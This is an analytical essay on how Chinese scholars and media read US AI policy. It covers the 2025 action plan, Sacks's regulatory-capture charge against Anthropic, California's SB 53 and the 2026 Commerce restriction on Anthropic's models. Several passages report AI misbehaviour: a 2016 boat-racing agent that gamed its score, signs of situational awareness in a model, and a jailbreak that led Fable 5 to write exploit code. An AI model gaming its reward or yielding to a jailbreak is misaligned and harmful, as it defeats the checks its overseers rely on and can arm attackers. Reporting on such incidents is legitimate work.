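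Two academic articles go further. In one, *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("A new stage of China-US AI competition under Trump 2.0", 2025), Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University in Shanghai see an ambition to build "unipolar hegemony" in three policies taken together: intervention in industry, selective decoupling from China, and an AI alliance centred on the United States. They think Washington used to want to stay ahead but now wants to lock in its lead, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have come so close.

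US chip policy that summer did not fit this account perfectly. Lu and Cai report that Washington effectively barred sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then let them resume in July if Nvidia gave it about 15% of the revenue. They explain the reversal as a way to take market share from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers while earning money. That may be right, but if both banning and allowing sales count as suppression, it is hard to say which chip policy would be evidence against the theory. A government that wanted money and was divided about China might have made the same decisions.

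Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026) pay more attention to exports. *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power"), on a Fudan University website, argues that earlier presidents treated AI mainly as a tool, whereas Trump treats it as part of national power and of his own. In their account, exports produce power by creating dependence. A country accepts a complete American package in return for technology, training and computing power. Its chips and data centres are then hard to replace, so its infrastructure depends on American suppliers. It loses discourse power over standards, supply chains and data, and helps to spread rules that Washington made alone.

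The action plan supports much of this. The White House wanted to export American systems partly to stop rivals from making America's allies "dependent on foreign adversary technology", so it plainly believed that AI suppliers gain leverage over their customers. But Chinese suppliers would gain the same leverage. In a July 2026 report on AI governance, Fudan University researchers write that cooperation with developing countries should not create new technological dependence, which suggests they see the problem.

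Cai and Wang are less convincing when they say that Trump no longer divides friends from enemies by ideas such as democracy and values. The export programme is open to any country that will join the alliance, and they point out that Washington has courted the United Arab Emirates. But the plan also refers to "shared values", open models "founded on American values" and authoritarian influence.

Xiao Qian, writing for the website China-US Focus, is the mildest of the four. *Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao, 2025), which Tsinghua's CISS reposted that September, refers throughout to American "leadership" and never to hegemony. It concentrates on American data centres, energy and chip factories, and does not discuss the export controls aimed at China or the passage on Chinese influence. The article is in English and is probably meant for American readers, which may explain some of the restraint.

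| Analysis | Safety rules | Removal of rules | Chips, standards and exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and Wu, quoting Zhou Mi | A shared challenge for humanity | Reported without criticism | Main complaint, especially export controls |
| Lu and Cai | Biden's attempt to combine safety with leadership | A means to American dominance | Main source of "unipolar hegemony" |
| Cai and Wang | Under Biden, also part of a contest with authoritarian states | Raises the risk of misuse and loss of control | Main source, through dependence on American systems |
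| Xiao | Constraints that Trump wants to remove | A means to American leadership | Chip production at home; no charge of hegemony |

None of the four presents the safety rules themselves as the main instrument of American power. Cai and Wang come closest when they say that the Biden administration feared AI's dangers partly because accidents and abuses could damage the legitimacy of American democracy and weaken the United States in its competition with other systems. This gives safety rules a geopolitical purpose, but Cai and Wang still treat the dangers as real and regard Trump's neglect of them as a change for the worse.

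The sample is small, and its members are not wholly independent. Lu was an invited expert at the same Tsinghua centre in 2023, according to the author notes in Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023), *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* ("Building international rules for AI development"), a report from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. One web search each for the Shanghai Institutes, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations found no reading of the action plan, but so few searches cannot show that none exists.

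### Industry inside the government

The three scholarly analyses attribute deregulation to particular people. Xiao says that the "tech right", a movement of conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors, heavily influenced the plan, and that Sacks played a central part in drafting it. Xiao connects the plan's contents to the movement's long-standing beliefs, including "permissionless innovation", the idea that developers should not need approval before trying something new. Xiao also writes that business leaders in formal and informal posts have brought national policy and industry interests closer together.

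Lu and Cai are more critical. They describe a small group of decision-makers who strongly oppose regulation, and warn that it may fail to assess the technology properly or balance the interests at stake. Cai and Wang write of a "revolving door" through which technology executives enter government. They add that the officials preparing the plan received 10,068 comments, including some from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and that Trump had received money from several technology companies.

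This comes close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or removed, though none of these authors uses the term. By Carpenter and Moss's standards, the evidence is incomplete. Anyone could answer the request for comments, and a former investor may oppose regulation out of conviction. To show capture, Cai and Wang would need to identify a useful rule the government dropped and show that companies had worked to remove it. Still, they give names and an account of how the influence worked, while Vance's speech and the White House plan express only a general suspicion of incumbents.

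Chinese scholars had thus already portrayed Sacks as industry's representative in the White House before he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture that October. A reader of Xiao or of Lu and Cai would have had some reason to see his accusation as one part of the technology industry attacking another.

Lu and Cai also summarize the tech right's case against safety rules, which differs from Vance's remark about incumbents. They say Sacks and his allies believe that any advance regulation in the name of safety or rights hands the strategic initiative to America's rivals. This belief is almost the opposite of the reading of AI safety as hegemony, though both could be true of different rules.

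The scholars' descriptions of the plan are partly inaccurate. Xiao is broadly right that it ties federal money to how lenient a state's rules are, but leaves out its promise to respect prudent state laws. Lu and Cai say that the plan gives nuclear energy strategic priority and makes small mobile reactors the main future power source for data centres. The plan mentions nuclear power only in a list of examples, beside geothermal energy, and does not mention small reactors. Lu and Cai submitted their article on 8 July, before the plan came out, and revised it in September, so they may have fitted the plan into an argument they had already made.

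### The passage that would have helped the hegemony reading

None of the four analyses mentions the tests of Chinese models, which were the best evidence for anyone arguing that safety work serves American power. The White House told CAISI, the renamed successor to the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, to publish, where appropriate, evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's line. A body set up to measure danger would then produce material for a political contest, and American exporters could use its findings against Chinese competitors.

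Some of these tests are defensible. A government should check for backdoors before a foreign model runs part of its electricity grid, and CAISI was also to examine American models for serious risks. Buyers may also want to know what a model censors. But the tests for political slant cover only one country's models. The White House addressed bias in American models by asking federal buyers to choose developers whose systems are "objective".

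A Chinese critic could therefore have argued that Washington was cutting safety rules for its own companies while still using safety testing against Chinese ones. That would have been more precise than Global Times' 2023 argument from chip controls. But it would have been about the government's use of a testing body, and would not have been evidence about whether a company like Anthropic exaggerates danger.

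### The Chinese plan and the proposed organisation

On 26 July, three days after the American plan appeared, the World AI Conference in Shanghai published the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Premier Li Qiang used his speech there to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization. Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, allows that the timing "may be coincidental". The conference is held every year, and Chinese officials need not have written their thirteen-point plan in those three days, but the timing invited comparison. Cairns's report for CNN made the contrast in its headline, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*.

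The Chinese plan does not mention the United States, hegemony or the proposed organisation. Its thirteen points call on governments, companies and researchers to cooperate on computing infrastructure, data, open-source software, energy use, standards and help for developing countries, with the UN as the main channel. The tenth point, on safety, calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, different levels of management for different risks, shared information about threats, and more research to make AI interpretable and transparent.

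Li was more pointed in his speech, warning that a few countries or companies might monopolise AI's development and benefits, according to CCPIT's *Why China's AI initiative is critically important* (2025). *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* reports that he also named a shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent as bottlenecks. He apparently meant American restrictions, though the report does not quote him saying so. His warning about companies resembles Vance's distrust of "massive" incumbents, but Li's remedy was a shared global framework of rules, and he did not suggest that companies wanted regulation to keep others out.

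### China as the responsible party

Some Chinese authors openly compared China's approach with Washington's. Lu and Cai describe the Chinese plan as open, inclusive and fair, and contrast it with a "closed" system under American leadership. Cai and Wang say that China is able and willing to follow a different path from American "technological hegemonism". In their conclusion, they call on China to protect a minimum of technical safety while keeping international cooperation open.

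Others praised the Chinese plan without discussing the American one. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan's China Institute, described it as a reflection on a "Western-dominated AI governance paradigm", but Liu's China Daily column, *A new paradigm* (2025), does not refer to anything Washington had published in July. Liang (2025) wrote in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for Xinhua, that the plan reflected broad international consensus. *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, 2025) called Li's proposed organisation a milestone that would help prevent AI from "becoming our master". Of these commentaries, it most clearly connects China's diplomacy with a fear of losing control.

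Most of these writers use "responsibility" to mean sharing AI more than being cautious with it. Liu puts development goals at the centre of the Chinese plan, praises its help for poorer countries, and discusses security in a single paragraph. The Fudan University report describes China as a supplier of international public goods such as open-source models and training. These writers were continuing China's older complaint about being excluded, and American deregulation gave them a second complaint, that Washington was careless.

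Chinese analysts also had a national interest in the comparison, as Lu and Cai openly acknowledge. They advise China to build a "normative advantage" in global AI governance, and they welcome Xi's wider governance initiative because it would bring China more discourse power. This interest doesn't mean the Chinese proposals are insincere.

### How well the contrast holds

China and the US did differ on multilateral cooperation. The Chinese government called for a global framework and wanted to work through the UN, while the White House regarded many UN and G20 efforts as burdensome or open to Chinese influence, and preferred an alliance of countries that buy American technology. The two governments also described their aims differently, with the White House declaring in the plan's first sentence that it wanted dominance.

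The two plans have more in common on safety research than the Chinese authors acknowledge. Both governments wanted interpretability research, tests of AI systems and better responses to emergencies. The American text is more specific about catastrophic misuse, because it names the weapons to test for and assigns the work to particular agencies, while the Chinese text refers to "risks" and "threats" in general. Cai and Wang overlook all of this when they write that Trump accelerates AI without a safety floor. Lu and Cai are more careful. They point out that new instructions from the White House budget office keep some risk management for federal agencies' own use of AI, and conclude that officials are trying to satisfy industry without abandoning all controls.

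The Chinese critics do have a point, though, because a research programme doesn't bind companies as a safety rule would. Under the American plan, a company could decline to have its model tested and release it anyway. The Chinese plan wouldn't stop the company either, since it is a non-binding appeal to the world. Comparing the two texts also leaves out China's domestic law, including its compulsory *anquan* evaluations of algorithms.

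China's claim to greater caution is weakest on the speed of AI adoption. A text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs encourages "bold experimentation" and calls for AI across manufacturing, health care, education and farming, with public bodies as "leaders and pacesetters" in using it. The White House asked for a "try-first" culture in American industry. The Chinese text adds that governments should regularly assess the safety of AI in public services, but the two governments are almost equally eager for speed. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* argues that the two strategies are converging, in part because both governments are hurrying adoption at home.

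Chinese domestic policy supports the same conclusion. Lu and Cai describe a national AI fund set up in January 2025 to support Chinese models, chips and computing power. At a Politburo study session that April, Xi called for self-reliance and an emphasis on applications, and in the same sentence for AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Lu and Cai also value open-source models partly because developers can distribute them as code, which American hardware controls don't cover. Sharing these models, which they recommend as generous to the developing world, therefore also helps China compete, much as the White House expected open American models to help the United States.

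The cooperation organisation's work may eventually be a better test than either document of China's claim to be the responsible party on safety. Xi announced its establishment at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 (Wu, *World AI Conference*, 2026). On the same day, Chinese government departments issued a further plan for international cooperation covering eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). If the organisation shares test results on dangerous models, or persuades its members to accept limits on them, China's claim will be stronger. If it mainly distributes Chinese models and computing power, it will look much like the American export programme that Cai and Wang criticise.

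## Was the White House accusation against Anthropic sound, and did Chinese commentators take it up in 2025?

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. Vance had voiced the same suspicion about incumbents without naming any. Sacks offered little evidence, and the charge fits the Californian law at the centre of the dispute badly, because that law puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A narrower and more plausible claim is that Anthropic stands to gain from laws that require what it already does. Searches found no Chinese article about the dispute from that autumn, but they were too limited to show that Chinese commentators ignored it.

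### Clark's essay and Sacks's post

Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, set off the quarrel on 13 October by publishing a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and turns on the light, hoping to see only clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, the light shows "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said he was optimistic about how far the technology would go and about people's ability to make it work for them, but also "deeply afraid".

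He gave several reasons. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 the month before, and its tests showed more signs of situational awareness. The model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew what it was. AI tools had also begun to write parts of the code for their own successors, and developers still could not reliably give a system the goals they intended. Clark's example was a boat-racing game from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI. The system they trained learned to score by driving through the same barrel over and over, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race.

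The speech's policy proposals are modest. Clark wanted AI companies to listen more to labour groups, religious leaders and the public, and he urged people to demand information from companies like his own about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. On misaligned systems, he said, "Force us to publish details on this." He did not mention any bill, or propose a licence or any other limit on who may build AI. Another passage might make some readers suspicious. In it, Clark said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover" for more ambitious measures and that some crisis would surely come. He wanted a transparency regime ready by then, along with policy ideas that he did not specify.

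Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was posting from his personal account, so this was more an official's opinion than a statement of government policy. But Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts and added his own attack.

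The reference to the states explains much of the anger. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that fifty sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt", according to Axios' *New AI battle*, and endorsed a major California bill after the moratorium failed in Congress.

Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he described Anthropic as "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and said it had backed the Californian bill only because Washington had made no progress on a national law. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would help the whole industry and might spare it the "reactive, restrictive"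 regulation imposed on nuclear power.

### Amodei's statement

Amodei published a longer answer on 21 October, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He did not name Sacks or use the words "regulatory capture". He listed what Anthropic and the administration had in common, including a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and Anthropic's public praise for the AI Action Plan. He said Anthropic worked with tens of thousands of start-ups and that damaging them would make no sense for the company. He pointed out that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, and objected that it would have blocked state laws without offering a federal law.

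The statement opens by strongly agreeing with Vance's recent comment that people should try to maximise the good AI does and minimise the bad. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, saw Amodei as using Vance's words against Sacks, while Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) described an effort to show that the company agreed with the White House. Amodei could easily have intended both.

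Amodei chose a convenient remark, though, and did not address Vance's question in Paris about who benefits when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules. By Amodei's own figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, so the question now applied to his company. He came closest to answering it when he defended the Californian law, which he said exempts every company with revenue below $500 million.

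### What the Californian law requires

The law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), by the state senator Scott Wiener. He had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of academics and other experts, and SB 53 is meant to carry out their recommendations. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September, and KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Newsom signed the bill at the end of the month.

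The best short account of the bill is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September. The bill imposes duties on a company only if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the most expensive training runs had reached. Those duties depend on whether the company and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

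| Duty | Model below 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶, revenue up to $500 million | Above 10²⁶, revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it yearly | No | No | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | No | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Yes, normally every three months |
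| Report serious incidents to the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Respect protections for whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |

Amodei's word "exempt" is therefore not quite right. A young company that trains a very large model and earns $50 million a year still has to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But its report on each new model need only include details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and contact information. Most companies would publish nearly all of that to attract customers. A start-up that sells legal software built on another company's model, and trains no large model of its own, has no duties.

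Even for the largest companies, the bill mostly requires disclosure. The safety framework must explain how the company handles catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The company must say how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, whether it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The bill sets no minimum standard for these measures, but it requires the company to follow its published framework and forbids materially false statements about risk.

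### What supports the accusation

Anthropic could gain from SB 53 by having to change less than its competitors. A company can meet the reporting requirement by putting the information in a "system card", the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. Anthropic already published system cards, including those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, its latest models when Amodei made his statement. A competitor that publishes less would have new work to do. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had described this pattern.

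However, the competitors that bear the heavier duties are companies like OpenAI, Google and Meta, not start-ups. They can easily afford these duties, and OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". So Anthropic might have gained a small advantage over firms as rich as itself or richer, which is not what Sacks had accused it of.

His complaint about a "regulatory frenzy" makes more sense if it refers to state laws in general. By opposing the moratorium, Anthropic helped keep every state free to regulate AI, and other states could pass laws without California's thresholds. A company with a large legal department can follow twenty different laws much more easily than a company with ten employees, so Anthropic could have harmed start-ups without asking for any rule against them. Others in the industry also worried about state laws. According to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses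 California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*, two officials of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that many state AI bills might violate the constitutional limits on interfering with trade between states.

But this is an argument about side effects, and capture requires intent. Anthropic said it wanted one federal standard, which would also relieve start-ups of the patchwork of state laws, and Amodei had proposed such a standard months earlier. To show that the company really preferred the patchwork, Sacks would have needed evidence that it had worked against a federal law strong enough to replace the state laws, and he did not present any in October 2025.

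Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, which cites Politico. The figure shows that the company was trying to influence policy, which nobody disputes, but not what it asked for. Anthropic also had positions on chip exports, energy and government contracts, and the quarterly total doesn't break down spending by issue.

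A critic might also say that SB 53 is only a first step. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the companies covered, so lawmakers could later lower the revenue threshold. That would take another law, though, because they removed an earlier provision letting the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation.

### Why the charge fits SB 53 badly

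Carpenter and Moss would ask whether policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and whether the industry caused the move. The most relevant change to SB 53 counts against Sacks's theory. Lawmakers raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million in an earlier version to $500 million, which eased the burden on companies between those figures, the ones most likely to grow into rivals of Anthropic. A firm that wanted to burden smaller competitors would have opposed that change.

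Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says the company supported the exemption and proposed an early version of it. The Assembly committee says lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, but does not say what part Anthropic played. There is no sign that Anthropic resisted the exemption.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three more business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. The committee warned that some of these groups may not have had time to react to the latest amendments. Still, large technology companies belong to several of them, and it would be odd for the groups to fight a law that protected their biggest members from competition. Under Stigler's theory, an industry seeks its own regulation, but here one company supported the rule and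 much of the industry did not want it.

The bill also imposed a light burden, which made it a poor way to close the market to competitors. Lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier and about 0.014% for Anthropic at its annualized revenue that October. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The bill's plan for a public computing cluster to support AI research could help newcomers, if the state finds money for it.

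"Principally responsible" is also an exaggeration. Three advocacy organisations sponsored SB 53, and many civil society and labour groups supported it. The state senate had passed it by 37 votes to none before Anthropic endorsed it, and 99 US senators voted to remove the moratorium. Anthropic's support was unusual among large AI companies and may have helped Newsom decide to sign, but legislators of both parties had their own reasons for wanting state laws.

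When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, three days after the amendments of 5 September, the bill no longer required audits and its fines were smaller. This timing suggests a different suspicion, which Sacks would not have wanted to raise, that the company was happy to support a weak law, perhaps hoping to avoid a stronger one. Clark had openly said that sensible rules now could prevent restrictive ones later. If Anthropic had pressed lawmakers to remove the audits, that would be some evidence of corrosive capture. But the committee's reference to opponents' concerns points to other companies and trade groups, and gives no reason to think that Anthropic asked for the removal.

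None of this shows that SB 53 is a good law. Sacks could have argued that it does little for safety, which would be a serious objection because the law lets companies write their own standards. But a law that requires so little is also unlikely to keep anyone out of the market.

### Was it fear-mongering?

The charge that Clark was spreading fear for profit is separate from whether SB 53 is a barrier. His language was frightening, and some of it went beyond the evidence he gave. Signs of situational awareness in a test do not show that a model is a "creature", and Clark said in a preamble that his policy views did not depend on whether AI systems are really self-aware. The weaker claim that developers don't fully understand these systems and can't fully predict them was enough for his argument. The White House had made a similar admission in its July plan.

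The boat-racing story is some evidence that Clark was sincere, because he and Amodei published it years before Anthropic existed. Sincerity does not rule out self-interest, as the theory of Bootleggers and Baptists allows. Anthropic's reputation also benefits it in ways unrelated to rules for competitors. For example, Axios suggested that the company's stance might help it hire researchers who care about safety.

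Axios also asked whether Anthropic was being hypocritical by expressing fear while raising and spending billions to advance the technology. The question is fair, and Clark's speech did not answer it. But a company can be inconsistent about risk without having captured its regulators, and nobody could tell from the answer whether California should require safety reports.

Over the following weeks White House officials added accusations of a different kind. Krishnan wrote that an "AI safety industrial complex" had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry about losing influence. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Fortune (2025) reported that by November he was also attacking effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Some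 of its members prioritize preventing disasters such as rogue AI.

These claims about ideology fit poorly with the original charge. Someone who wants regulation out of political or moral conviction is a Baptist in the R Street Institute's terms, not a bootlegger. Anthropic may contain both types, but evidence of its employees' connections to effective altruism would make it more likely that they believe what they say about danger, and would not show that they had invented the danger to make money.

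### What the other parties stood to gain

Sacks was a venture capitalist who had made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. Axios asked whether he and his White House colleagues, many of whom came from the same industry, could fairly accuse anyone else of capture. Start-up investors generally do better under light regulation, so his position suited people like him as much as SB 53 might have suited Anthropic. That doesn't make him wrong, but his accusation deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's denial, and neither can be judged by the speaker's motives.

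Almost everyone who joined the dispute had some stake in it. Reid Hoffman, who praised Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at Greylock, which had invested in the company. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's reply to Hoffman, runs a rival, xAI. The dispute was also political. Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president in 2024 and had once compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He said Anthropic had chosen to portray itself as the administration's foe.

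In The Hill's article *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings*, Kirsten Martin, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a simpler explanation of the hostility. She said that when a major company accepts regulation, it "makes everyone in the industry look selfish".

In November the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then reportedly preparing to leave Meta, made the charge more specifically. Anthropic had described a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher regulation in response. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to win rules that would disadvantage open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Amodei's defence does not fully answer this, because although start-ups that buy access to Claude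 are Anthropic's customers, those that adapt free models may be competitors taking business from it. However, SB 53 does not forbid anyone to release a model's weights, so LeCun's objection applies to rules that nobody had yet passed.

Sacks's charge was mostly wrong about SB 53, but it was a reasonable, if unproven, suspicion about what Anthropic might ask for in future. Sacks and Amodei were still arguing about it in August 2026, when the dispute had moved on to whether models should be tested before release, as Kahn (2026) described in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

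### How China came into the quarrel

Both sides said they were trying to beat China. A week before his post about Anthropic, Sacks answered critics who wanted a harder line towards Beijing by calling himself a "China hawk" in an interview (Bloomberg, *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance*, 2025). During the dispute he told a conference in San Francisco that China was the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to win the AI race. Krishnan warned that overregulation could cede the field to China.

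Amodei replied that the real danger to American leadership was selling China advanced chips that it could not make for itself, not a state law that applied only to the largest companies. He added that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to stop selling its services to companies under Chinese control, and that it had given up significant revenue by doing so. In December, Anthropic's head of national security testified to a Senate subcommittee under the title *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra 2025).

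Chinese commentators could have used statements from either Sacks or Amodei. Sacks, an American official, had accused a leading safety lab of acting in bad faith, and Amodei had said that his lab wanted to keep chips from China and preserve America's lead. But quoting either man with approval would have been awkward. Sacks wanted fewer safety rules so that the United States could win, while China's government was calling for more international cooperation on safety. Amodei's company, Anthropic, refused Chinese customers.

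### The search for Chinese coverage

Twelve web searches found no Chinese page on the dispute from October, November or December 2025. Ten of them, nine in Chinese, were for articles and used terms such as 萨克斯 (Sacks), Anthropic and 监管俘获 (regulatory capture). Some of these named the news site Guancha or the technology outlets 36Kr, Huxiu, TMTPost and IT Home. The other two covered news reports. A single search for Chinese reactions to LeCun's charge also found nothing. The results therefore don't show whether Chinese writers endorsed the charge or only relayed it, or whether they connected it with China or treated it as an American quarrel.

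This is weak evidence that Chinese commentators were silent. The web searches returned almost entirely English pages, and the news results began in June 2026, eight months after the dispute. The searches did not include Global Times or the phrase 恐惧营销 ("fear marketing"), which a Chinese editor might well have used to translate Sacks's "fear-mongering".

Someone in China probably wrote about the accusation, since it came from a senior official, contained a quotable phrase, and targeted a company that had cut off Chinese-controlled customers. The commercial technology press had good reason to run at least a translated summary. Such a summary would only relay the charge, and it remains unknown whether any columnist endorsed it in 2025.

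The earliest Chinese text the searches found on the conflict between Anthropic and the White House dates from 28 February 2026. In *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation* (2026), Fudan University researchers Yao and Li ask who defines the "guardrails and narrative" of AI safety. They begin with the American military's use of Claude, not with start-ups or California.

Later Chinese articles took up Sacks's argument directly. In June 2026, after Washington had restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, the financial news site Wallstreetcn ran *Fable下架，Anthropic自作自受* ("Fable withdrawn: did Anthropic bring it on itself?"), a short item built on Sacks's accusation. That August, the business outlet Yicai published Gao Ya's *分散还是集中？硅谷AI监管之争日渐激烈* ("Disperse or concentrate? Silicon Valley's dispute over AI regulation intensifies"), which explains the term 监管俘获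 ("regulatory capture"), gives both men's arguments at length, and treats the matter as a division within Silicon Valley. Chinese interest may have grown between 2025 and 2026, but the news searches can't establish this because they reached back only to June 2026 and would have missed equally full coverage of the first round.

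## How did Chinese commentators respond when Washington restricted Anthropic's models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, after officials learned of a way around the safeguards on one of them. The administration in which Vance serves had now restricted an American company's products on safety grounds, sixteen months after his speech in Paris.

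Chinese commentators disagreed about what the order meant. An article on the technology site TMTPost found it ironic but took the danger seriously. Two authors in China Daily saw it as Washington tightening its control over AI. In August, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, complained that Washington regulated its own companies too little. The China Daily and Yuyuan Tantian pieces both support the hegemony reading, but for nearly opposite reasons.

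### How Washington came to want testing

The change began with Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic at first let only about 50 companies use a preview. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, though Anthropic denied the shortage. By early May officials were discussing a government review of powerful models before release, much like the Biden policy that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, early access to their models.

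Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that restricted Anthropic. A year earlier, when he renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he had complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Chinese critics of American export controls say much the same.

The White House also needed Anthropic. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reported on 1 May that other agencies were testing Mythos, even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of Claude. By then, Sacks had left his post as AI adviser for a seat on a presidential advisory council. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes influence passing to Lutnick and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector.

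In May the White House had also drafted an executive order inviting developers to report on their most advanced models, but Trump postponed it, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. On 2 June he issued a slimmer order on voluntary testing before release. It explicitly barred compulsory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

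### What the June order required

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of organisations, to help them defend software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards with suitably worded requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

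Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The letter did not specify the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

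The legal basis was shaky. Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that letting someone query a model counts as exporting it, because the user never receives its weights or code.

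The two sides also disagreed about the danger. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. It reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If so, the Amazon finding gave foreign attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic also says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so officials had some reason to fear a worse jailbreak.

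On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Global Trade Alert, *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards.

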